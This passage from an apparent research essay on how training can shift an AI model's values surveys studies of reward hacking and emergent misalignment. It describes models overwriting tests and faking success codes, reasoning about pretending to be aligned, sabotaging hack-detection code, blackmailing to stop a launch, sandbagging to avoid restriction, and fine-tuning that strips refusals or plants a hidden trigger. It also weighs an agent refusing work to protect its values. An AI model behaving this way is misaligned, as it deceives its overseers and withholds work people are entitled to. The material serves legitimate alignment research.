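| Answers without the tool | 27.1 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 6.6 |
| Removes the safety check | 32.8 | 10.4 | 45.7 | 22.9 |
| Invents recent facts | 65.8 | 63.4 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

During training, the cheating o3-mini got worse on the tool test while its strictly graded copy got better. The effects of cheating did spill over into other behaviour, but they were nothing like a wish to rule the world. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers by the same team, suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how they would behave elsewhere. Someone who is good at fooling a careless grader is probably also good at covering up unfinished work, but doesn't have to hate people.

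Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a much broader change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first made sure a pretrained model knew several ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a code that signals success before any test has run. In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts that resemble ordinary web pages, that described the cheats. In the other, they described the cheats in the prompt. They then trained the model on coding tasks taken from Anthropic's real training.

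This preparation was apparently necessary, because Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find the cheats unaided (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*). Its researchers therefore raised the starting probability of cheating, much as the contaminated fine-tuning did in the puzzle experiment.

The training rewarded the model only for passing tests, but when it learned to cheat, its scores on misalignment evaluations rose sharply. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It also cooperated with people who described malicious aims.

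Anthropic's researchers then gave the model standard safety training, in which it learns from ratings of its replies in ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tests, where it works through a task in many steps with tools. The effects of safety training had also spilled over, but only to situations that looked like the conversations. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did closing the loopholes or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting).

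### Attempts to repeat the result on open models

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect and included hints about two ways of cheating in the prompt. They ran each version of the training five separate times. One version used the same problems with the loopholes closed.

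They averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The other two came from separate scenarios. In one, the model learned that a system able to detect misalignment was about to go into use, and it had material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the launch. In the other, a trading assistant could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking securities law.

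Misalignment rose when cheating began and did not rise in the runs that never learned to cheat. The five cheating runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lasted 24 steps, and nearly all of the change happened during the switch from honest attempts to cheating. After that the model stopped learning. Its training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce once every attempt cheats and gets full marks. The factor p · (1 − p) in the averaged formula reflects this, since it is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and largest when p is 1/2. An agent could therefore go through most of its value drift in a short stretch of training and then seem stable.

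Other attempts have been less successful. Yudelson and Ivanov write that the UK government's AI Security Institute trained four open models, with 7 billion to 120 billion weights, on competitive programming problems. The models cheated consistently, but their misalignment varied a good deal from run to run. It appeared mainly in the blackmail and framing scenarios, and the overall rate reached only about 4 to 12 percent in the highest cases.

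In Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiments, the answer was close to no. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding environments with holes in their scoring. Unlike Anthropic, they never told the models about the holes, but the models found them fairly easily. They overwrote test files, printed the expected answers and loaded dummy modules. When GPT-OSS could not alter the tests, it learned to replace the program that runs commands with one that always reports success, often after writing "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

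The cheating spread to environments that differed in structure from the training ones. In one, a model asked to speed up a long calculation did the calculation before the timer started. But misalignment scores stayed at about zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except in the blackmail scenario, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Telling the models in the strongest terms that reward hacking was evil, while continuing to reward it, did not misalign them either.

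The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on supplied examples, but not when the researchers rewarded them for their own behaviour. This is the most direct comparison anyone has made between imposed and self-generated training data, and it supports the avoidance argument.

It is unclear why not, and the researchers list several possibilities. Their environments called for many different tricks, so the models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of coming to see themselves as cheats. It may also matter that nearly all the environments involved software. The training may have been too short or badly tuned, since it went less well for Kimi. Perhaps a model also needs to have the idea of reward hacking, from documents or prompts, before practising it brings up everything the model associates with it. They doubt this is strictly necessary,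 because Anthropic got its result with prompts alone, but a prompt might play a similar part. A reader of the post suggested that Claude's character may be more consistent across contexts, which would make it harder to corrupt in unusual situations but also make any corruption spread further.

The same rewards can fit several dispositions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, not to look for the coin. Rewarding a model for passing a faulty test is just as ambiguous. It can teach the model a particular trick, a taste for high scores or the habits of a dishonest character, and each would show up in different situations that the model hasn't visited. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned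 mostly tricks. The models tended to give up when the first thing they tried in a new environment failed, whereas one would expect a model that wanted a high score to keep trying.

The published record probably overstates how often hacking leads to broad misalignment. Another reader wrote that a number of private attempts to produce the effect through reinforcement learning, some of them before the Anthropic study, had failed and gone unpublished. There's no way to check the number, but the published record is about what we would expect if researchers published striking positive results and shelved null ones.

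### Evidence from developers' own training

All of these experiments used environments that researchers had made easy to exploit or had chosen because they were easy to exploit. It is harder to find out what happens when released models are trained, because developers publish little about it.

OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced the company's o3 model, before any safety training. They found no sign of a villainous character, and no misalignment on two of the tests from the Anthropic study. Successful hacking stayed very rare throughout, so this isn't a clean test of whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour.

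The model's habit of reasoning about how its work would be graded or monitored did spread, and it grew more common even when nothing in the task mentioned grading or monitoring. In alignment tests, which were not part of this training, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. It also began to search for the grader in environments where it assumed there was one. The researchers consider this habit useful in almost any training that gives rewards, and harmless by itself. But a model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is checking may stop doing so when it believes nobody is.

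The later stages of o3's training, including its safety training, had uneven effects. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent by release. In one where it could deliberately do badly on a test to avoid being restricted, misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

Qi, Wright and colleagues come closer to the Anthropic result in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model they call Hacker-Opus. Because the version they started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, they regard reward hacking as a plausible cause of the misalignment behind the incidents they discuss. But a comparison with the starting version alone can't separate the effect of reward hacking from the effects of everything else the training changed. They also warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate in very large amounts of reinforcement learning,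 and that it will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that early versions of an open model tended to hack their rewards in software repair tasks. The developers added training examples based on these cases. They also had a separate "hack agent" search the environments for loopholes, and closed the ones it found until it could find no more. They report that the added examples improved the model's alignment, but don't say how far the early hacking had affected its behaviour on other kinds of task.

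### Shortcuts inside ordinary work

An agent in the Anthropic experiment could not have protected itself by staying out of situations it recognised as corrupting, because the tasks were ordinary programming exercises. As with the requests for car advice, it would have had to avoid particular actions within the task. That kind of avoidance can still help a good deal. In the two papers that found the clearest spread from hacking to other behaviour, the models had been told how to cheat, and safety training beforehand reduced the damage to o3-mini. An agent with firm dispositions and no one prompting it to cheat is better placed to protect its values than the models in most of these experiments.

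The push towards a shortcut also depends on how much more reward it gets than honest work, which is the factor G in the averaged formula. If the shortcut always passes and an honest attempt passes nine times in ten, G is 0.1, and the agent needs ten times as many attempts as the table shows before the shortcut reaches 50 percent. If honest work can't pass at all, as in Jose and Stastny's problems with wrong tests, G is 1 and the table's figures apply unchanged. The behaviour of real models is consistent with this. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini cheated when it could not find a correct solution, and that some of the models they trained turned to cheating once their honest performance stopped improving. GPT-OSS sometimes tried an honest solution first and cheated when that failed.

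So the tasks most likely to change an agent are those slightly beyond its ability, which are also the tasks developers most want to train on. A shortcut in such a task may not look like a shortcut. In one case in *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent that had to repair a software fault wrote that it would check for a more recent fix, then installed a published version of the program and read the source code. A working programmer might do the same, but in that environment it counted as reward hacking.

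## Could an agent tell which experiences to avoid?

The avoidance argument's second premise is that an agent can foresee which situations would change its values. The hazards in Turner's stories are easy to spot, such as a reward button or a berry worth a hundred ordinary ones. Wrong advice and rewarded cheating are harder to spot, but an agent that checked its answers could still find something wrong with them. The premise is harder to defend when training changes a model's behaviour even though nothing in the examples is wrong.

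### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning data were widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, including LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of questions about images. Before and after the fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering eleven categories of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that received the worst score.

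| Model | Training set | Before | After one pass through the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

(The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instruction to the model.)

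Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data did not reliably add to it. Afterwards, the model was consistently most likely to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. A helpful answer to a harmless request and a compliant answer to a harmful one probably use many of the same weights.

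This loss of refusals is weaker evidence of value drift than emergent misalignment is, because a model that now answers a question about fraud has not acquired a wish to defraud anyone. But a well-behaved agent would want to keep its disposition to refuse, and it would find no dangerous lessons to avoid in a set of cooking tips and summaries.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on a new identity, the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and carries out harmless requests. After ten passes of training on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3 percent of the test requests. The original model, given the same instruction to be obedient, did so for none. GPT-4 and the commercial moderation tools the researchers tried flagged none of the ten examples, although GPT-4 had flagged all 100 in a separate, openly harmful set.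 A careful reader might still have caught them, because GPT-4 was looking for harmful content. An agent that asked how the examples would change it might well have been suspicious of the new name.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model loses more of its safety behaviour when the new training data resemble the data that taught it that behaviour. When the two sets were less alike, the resulting model's harmfulness score was up to 10.33 percent lower. This agrees with the overlap formula and with the earlier finding that a change of format protected what a model had learned first. The result suggests that an agent could look for this resemblance, but it would have to know which examples gave it its good dispositions, and models don't normally have a record of that. Awkwardly, the rule also implies that the riskiest lessons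 would be those closest to what the agent already does well.

### Why a harmless update can turn harmful

Results from 2023 show that fine-tuning a model on a harmless task often weakens its good conduct. This is surprising if that conduct depends sharply on only a few directions among the model's billions of weights, because an update for an unrelated task should then hardly affect it. On average, a random direction in a space of n dimensions has a share d/n of its squared length inside any given set of d dimensions. With a thousand sensitive directions among seven billion weights, the share is about one part in seven million.

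One reason is that updates are not random. The other is that training can begin at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. Suppose a model has just two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. Its good conduct depends only on y, and any movement of y does damage equal to ½y². The model is now fine-tuned to reduce this loss:

L = −x − xy

At the start, changing y doesn't help with the task, so training changes only x. Once x has grown, the product xy makes y useful too, and training begins to change it. After a short training time t, x is about t, y is about t²/2, and the damage is about t⁴/8. The damage is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.15 at t = 1, roughly 12,000 times as much.

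The Alignment Instability Condition generalizes this example. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes its curvature. A third matrix, F, called the Fisher information, measures how quickly the model's good answers become less probable as the weights move in each direction. The d directions along which F is largest are the sensitive ones, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The condition has three parts:

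1. F is at least λ along each sensitive direction, and its values along all the other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The first update almost misses the sensitive directions: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature bends later updates towards them: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

When all three conditions hold, damage (the fall in the average log-probability the model gives ideal answers) grows early in training at least as fast as about γ²t⁴/8, once t is well above 2ε/γ. In the two-weight example, γ is 1 and ε is 0.

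The law rests on strong assumptions. The model must start out behaving ideally, so that any movement along a sensitive direction makes it worse. The loss must be smooth, training must follow the gradient continuously, and the result covers only an initial stretch of training of unknown length. The third part is also an assumption about how a task and a model fit together, and it may not hold for a given pair. So the law explains how harmless training could do damage, but it doesn't prove that it must.

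The fourth-power law makes it harder for an agent to test an experience by trying a little of it. If the first update already points along a sensitive direction, the damage grows with the square of training time, so a trial one-tenth as long as the full training causes about a hundredth of the eventual damage. Under the fourth-power law, the same trial causes about a ten-thousandth, which no ordinary test would detect.

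### No separate region to guard

An agent that could read its own weights, like the robot in Turner's diamond story, might inspect each weight update instead of judging which experiences to avoid. It could reject any update that changed the weights along directions its good conduct depends on. This would also block useful learning unless that learning changed the weights along separate directions.

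Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five open models with between one and seven billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights afterwards and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. The two updates lay within the candidate directions to the same degree. Compared with keeping an equally large random part of an update, keeping only the part within those directions made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful.

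The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, and deleted the candidate directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but mathematics accuracy also fell, and it fell faster than when they deleted random directions. When they compared useful, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activations.

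This is compatible with the persona directions described earlier, which researchers could add to a model to make it misbehave, because a direction that controls misbehaviour can also have other uses. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions during fine-tuning, the model could no longer learn the narrow task either. Ponkshe and colleagues' result is also compatible with the first part of the Alignment Instability Condition, since good conduct may depend on a small number of directions that useful learning also needs. The result covers only subspaces, which are flat regions that a list of directions can define, so a more complicated boundary could still exist. An agent that used a flat boundary as its filter would reject much of what it wanted to learn.

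### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the dangerous part of an experience has no meaning that a reader could notice. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the procedure on small open models. One copy of a model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

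Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about one small gradient step, and its core fits into a few lines. The teacher and student start from the same weights. Some training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Let h(x) be an output that the student will copy on input x, and let J be its gradient with respect to the weights. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J · δ. If the student takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the square of that difference, its weights move by

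Δθ = η · (J · δ) · J

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

Δθ · δ = η · (J · δ)²

A square is never negative, so whichever input x the student copies the teacher on, its step either has a component towards the teacher's new weights or has no component along that direction.

The link with spillover is clearer if the teacher's movement came from a single update that raised its score in some situation B, so that δ = α · ∇θ z(B). The student's score at B then changes by

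Δz(B) ≈ η · α · K(B, x)²

where K(B, x) is the overlap between the score at B and the copied output. In ordinary spillover, the sign of the overlap decides whether a disposition gets stronger or weaker. Here the overlap enters twice, once when the teacher's change alters the output and again when copying that output alters the student, so the sign cancels. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result for networks with many outputs, where a matrix that cannot reverse the direction of change takes the place of the square.

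The conditions matter as much as the result:

- Teacher and student must start from the same weights, or very nearly. Otherwise the two overlaps belong to different networks, and their product can have either sign. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the two networks need the same internal structures linking a bias to a pattern of outputs, and that networks with different starting points rarely develop them.
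- The copied outputs must register the teacher's change, which means that K(B, x) cannot be zero. Li and colleagues show that the transfer weakens when the student copies too few outputs, or when the inputs use different parts of the network from the task.
- The theorem holds only near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees the direction of the first step, not of a whole training run. A teacher that has moved further sends a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

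In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens beyond the first training step. They used small networks with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned purpose. A teacher network learned to recognize digits using only the ten. A student network, which started with the same initial weights as the teacher, learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognized an average of 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

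At each step, the researchers compared the gradient for copying the extra outputs with the gradient for recognizing digits. The two pointed slightly the same way on 78 percent of steps, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small shared component, accuracy dropped to 10 percent, while the student copied the outputs just as well as before. An agent that measured so little overlap between an experience and its values would reasonably conclude that the experience was safe, even though the same overlap, repeated over a few hundred updates, was enough to teach the student most of a skill.

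In language models, however, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes that it disappears if someone paraphrases the data or shuffles the numbers within the answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also disappears when training changes all the weights instead of a small add-on. The effect also varied unpredictably with the add-on's size, or rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, one for eagles at rank 64, and one for dolphins at no rank they tried.

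The spillover also depended on context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. With a rank-32 add-on, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9 percent when it was absent, compared with 8.9 percent before fine-tuning. Training on numbers therefore changed the student's answers about animals, but mostly when the instruction used in training was present.

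Blank and colleagues found that the student had mostly learned to shift its activations in a single direction, the same one in which the instruction to love the animal had shifted the teacher's. They too saw the trait pass on only with small add-ons. The transfer also required an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent failed because a few very large gradients drowned out the signal. The theorem describes plain gradient descent, so it can't fully explain what happens in language models.

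An agent that learns only from scores on its own answers has no teacher with different values, so it can't pick up a teacher's values this way. That can happen when the agent trains on text from a related model, such as an earlier version of itself or a copy working under other instructions. This is common because, as Kitkana and Arora mention, developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher's. Such an agent could read every number in its training data and still be unable to tell which animal the teacher preferred or whether the teacher was honest.

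### Who could have predicted the change?

Experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey run before Betley and colleagues published their insecure-code results. The survey shows that the first case was surprising, but later cases may be easier to predict. Anyone who has since read about those results, including a language model, would be wary of training a model on bad medical advice. Still, an agent can only learn about known hazards from published cases, so it could miss a new kind of hazard, as the experts did.

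Researchers with access to a model's internals can predict some of its behaviour after fine-tuning better than chance. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded how strongly the model's activations on each test question pointed along 150 random directions. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict the fine-tuned model's scores from these measurements, and tested it on other questions. They also compared each misaligned model with the raw pretrained network that developers had turned into the assistant. The two tended to behave worst on the same questions, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

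To fit the statistical model behind these forecasts, Zhang and colleagues needed scores from a model that had already been through the bad training. An agent could get those scores only by letting a copy of itself have the experience first. The forecasts also cover only where damage will appear after training on a given data set, not which data sets are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that the data matter, since otherwise every data set would have produced the same pattern of scores across the questions.

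Blank and colleagues could predict, without training a student, which subliminal traits a teacher would pass on. For each of 16 animals, they took the direction in which the instruction shifted the teacher's activations and added it to the original model. The more this made the model favour the animal, the more the trait passed to a student, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and no student picked up the preference. But the researchers knew which animal to test for, whereas an agent given a file of numbers would have to guess the trait before it could run the test.

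Models can sometimes report afterwards that training has altered them, as GPT-4o did after its training on insecure code. But the report comes too late for avoidance, and it comes from the altered model, which may have lost the motive to act on it. Turner's diamond robot avoids this problem by testing updates on a copy and keeping the old version in reserve.

Testing a copy works only if the tests reach the situations in which its behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that gave harmful answers to requests ending in three particular words and refused requests without them. On ordinary test requests, the fine-tuned model gave the most harmful kind of answer 4.2 percent of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8 percent. With the three words added, the rate was 63.3 percent. The researchers hid this behaviour deliberately, and everyday training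 is unlikely to hide its effects so neatly. But the wolf-loving student's preference was hidden in a similar way by accident, and a tester who left out Qwen's standard instruction would have seen almost no sign of it.

### Avoidance depends on the same weights

Even an agent that knew exactly which situation to avoid would have to keep avoiding it for as long as training continued. Its tendency to avoid that situation is stored in the shared weights, so spillover from training on other situations can weaken it, just as churn can change which way an agent prefers to go at the entrance to a maze.

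Earlier, w₂ was the weight of the feature "nobody is checking", and rewarded shortcuts in the storeroom raised it from −2 to 0. The example now also has a fork in a corridor, where the agent can turn towards B, the unchecked place it avoids, or carry on. The score for turning towards B is −3 + w₂, where −3 is the weight of a feature that marks the fork. The storeroom and the fork share only the feature "nobody is checking". The table assumes that the agent passes the fork 50 times and that nothing it does there or in B causes further updates.

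| w₂ | Enters B at one fork | Never enters B in 50 forks | Takes the shortcut once in B | At least one shortcut in B over 50 forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7% | 71% | 12% | 4% |
| −1 | 1.8% | 40% | 27% | 22% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 9% | 50% | 70% |

The agent's dispositions to avoid B and to behave well there weaken together, so the chance that it misbehaves in B at least once rises from 4 to 70 percent. The first visit to B would then cause the updates the agent had been trying to prevent.

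Rewarding the agent for turning away would not help much, because it is already well practised at turning away and so each reward produces only a small update. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, each successful refusal at the fork lowers the score for entering B by about 0.007. The first rewarded shortcut in the storeroom raises that score by 0.44, enough to cancel 66 refusals. At first the agent takes the shortcut on only about one storeroom visit in eight, but the average visit still raises the score by about eight times as much as a refusal lowers it.

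The erosion depends on how firm the avoidance was. If the fork's own weight were −10 instead of −3, the chance of never entering B in 50 forks would stay above 99.7 percent throughout. An agent that always took its more probable action would also stay out in every row of the table, because it would enter only if the score rose above zero. Its behaviour would show no erosion before it began entering every time.

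If the fork shared no feature with the storeroom, the agent's avoidance of B would not erode. But an agent that avoids a place for a reason has to represent that reason. This agent avoids B because nobody is checking there, so any other experience that changes how much it cares about being checked also changes how strongly it avoids B. An arbitrary rule unrelated to its other concerns, such as never turning left at that fork, would not have this problem, but it would not protect the agent at other entrances to B.

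A chat model cannot choose its prompts, but it can refuse them, and refusal is the closest it comes to avoidance. The 2023 experiments can therefore be read as measuring how much ordinary training weakens avoidance. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave the most harmful kind of answer to 0.3 percent of the harmful requests before it was trained on Alpaca, and to 16.1 percent afterwards.

### The cost of avoiding everything doubtful

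An agent that can't tell which experiences are dangerous could avoid all that might be. To estimate how many it would have to avoid, suppose that it could predict the harm of each experience about as well as Zhang and colleagues predicted behaviour on test questions, explaining 20 to 50 percent of the variation, and that predicted and actual harm both follow bell curves. To avoid 90 percent of the most harmful 1 percent of its experiences, the agent would have to turn down about 17 percent of all experiences if its predictions explained 50 percent of the variation, and about half if they explained 20 percent. Only about one in twenty of the experiences it turned down would be among the most harmful 1 percent in the first case, and one in fifty in the second.

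An agent that refused half its work would be of little use to anyone, including itself if it values getting the work done. The robot that wanted trash in the can would leave half of it on the floor to protect its future desire to tidy. Its values still wouldn't be fully protected, because the filter would miss the gradual drift through everyday interactions that one of Turner's readers warned about.

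An agent whose developers choose its tasks can't avoid a situation by refusing, because it has already entered the situation by the time it declines, and the scoring rule scores the refusal like any other action. If refusals earn less than attempts, training makes them rarer. By the averaged formula, this doesn't happen to an agent that is certain to refuse, because it never makes the attempt that would earn more. But an agent that refuses nine times in ten makes the attempt on the tenth, gets the reward, and becomes a little less likely to refuse next time. An agent that can't tell which experiences are dangerous has good reason to be in doubt, and an agent in doubt tends to refuse only some of the time.

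## Does it matter how the model understands what it is doing?

An agent that can neither choose its tasks nor safely refuse them might still affect what it learns from them. A gradient update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded act, and very different computations can produce the same act. For example, someone may lie to a friend out of spite or to keep a surprise party secret. Rewarding the lie would strengthen the spite in the first case and the party planning in the second.

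In the REINFORCE rule, the situation s is everything the network receives as input. For a language model, that is all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and anything the model has already written. If the surrounding text changes, the gradient changes too, even when the act and the reward stay the same.

### Credit goes to the thoughts behind the act

Turner's 2022 proposal, that an agent could escape value drift by imagining a good deed as the reward arrives, relied on this. He argued that a brain never observes the world directly, so what it learns from a reward depends only on its own state at the time, which he called the mental context. Suppose captors blindfold someone, lead them to expect a lollipop, and imitate its smell and texture while stimulating their taste buds with electricity. Turner thinks the victim would not develop a liking for electricity,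 because they had no thoughts about electricity for the reward to strengthen.

By the same reasoning, a prisoner whose kidnapper stimulates his reward circuits could become kinder if he had convinced himself that he was saving a puppy. Turner later called this trick unworkable for real people, but he uses a milder version. When a friend praises his writing, he turns his attention to the careful thinking behind it, so that the reward strengthens the thinking and not the wish for approval. He adopted this practice on a hunch, without a tight argument that it works.

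Peli Grietzer, applying Turner's theory, gave an example that involves no pretence. A man who cares about mathematics studies it every evening. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before sitting down to work. The work goes terribly, but he has a good time, so the reward slightly strengthens the decision to take ketamine before studying. He has also learned that ketamine ruins his studying, so his strong attachment to mathematics now counts against taking it. This outweighs the effect of a single reward, and he ends up more averse to ketamine than before. Grietzer concluded that an agent can try things fairly freely without great risk of value drift, and without elaborate reasoning about its own training.

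Grietzer also proposed a test. An agent learns a game that rewards it for jumping high, and picks up items that change how high it can jump. The researchers then introduce green potions, which lower the agent's jumps but multiply its reward by enough to leave it better off. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, but he allowed that the outcome might depend on which grew faster, its habit of drinking them or its knowledge of what they do. Red potions would raise the jumps and lower the reward. He wondered whether experience with those would lead the agent to represent reward as separate from jumping, and so to treat green potions more as a reward maximizer would.

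This was an idea for an experiment, not a result, and it relies on the agent learning the consequences of an act at least as fast as the reward strengthens the act. REINFORCE and GRPO don't train a network to predict consequences, so an agent trained only by these methods would already need to know them. The protection is also narrow, because the man's attachment to mathematics counts against ketamine only on evenings when he means to study. The same reward may have made him more willing to take it on a free evening, when nothing counts against it.

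### Why an expected act teaches less

In the storeroom example, an instruction can change what the agent learns. The agent earns rewards for a shortcut in the storeroom and avoids B, another place where nobody is checking. The weight of the feature they share, that nobody is checking, starts at −2. We now add a third feature, which is active whenever a task comes with a particular instruction, and every training task in the storeroom comes with that instruction. The table compares three versions after ten rewarded shortcuts, with the same learning rate of 0.5 as before.

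| Instruction during training | Its starting weight | Shortcut in the storeroom at the start | Shortcut at B afterwards, without the instruction | Shortcut at B afterwards, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | 50% | – |
| Unrelated to shortcuts | 0 | 12% | 38% | 74% |
| Asks for the shortcut | +4 | 88% | 16% | 94% |

Before training, the probability of taking the shortcut at B without the instruction was 12 percent in every version. A request for the shortcut keeps it near that level for two reasons. The agent already takes a requested shortcut 88 percent of the time, so the factor 1 − p is small and each reward changes the weights only slightly. A third of each update also goes to the instruction's weight, which has no effect when the instruction is absent. The unrelated instruction protects only in the second way.

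The table counts rewarded shortcuts, and an agent learning from its own attempts takes more of them when it is told to. The first visit to the storeroom therefore changes the weights by about the same amount on average with or without the request, since p · (1 − p) is the same whether the probability p of taking the shortcut is 12 or 88 percent. After that, the changes shrink for the agent with the request and grow for the agent without it, until that agent takes the shortcut half the time.

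The last column shows the request's lasting effect. When the instruction is present at B, the agent takes the shortcut 94 percent of the time, up from 88 percent before training.

### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues tested this idea in their insecure-code study. They kept the flawed programs the same but rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request explains the flawed code, so there is no need to assume that the assistant is malicious. Because the programs were identical in both versions, the code alone can't have caused the broad misalignment.

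The protection was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the eight standard questions inside a wrapper that resembled the training requests, describing the answer as material for a class and saying it contained no deliberate errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the wrapper was used. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3 percent.

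### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting turns the teaching-purpose control into a general method. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. Two teams developed the idea separately and published it in the same month.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, rewriting the answers to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained on these answers learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals.

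Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on three sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. Unpopular tastes aren't malicious, but they propose that the model treats such examples as evidence of ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for that evidence in advance. The inoculated models kept the narrow habits and still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

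An instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also prevented broad misalignment. A closely worded placebo, which said only that the model writes code for users, did not, nor did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of how surprising the training examples are. An instruction that makes the examples more probable leaves less for training to change, which corresponds to the small factor 1 − p in the table.

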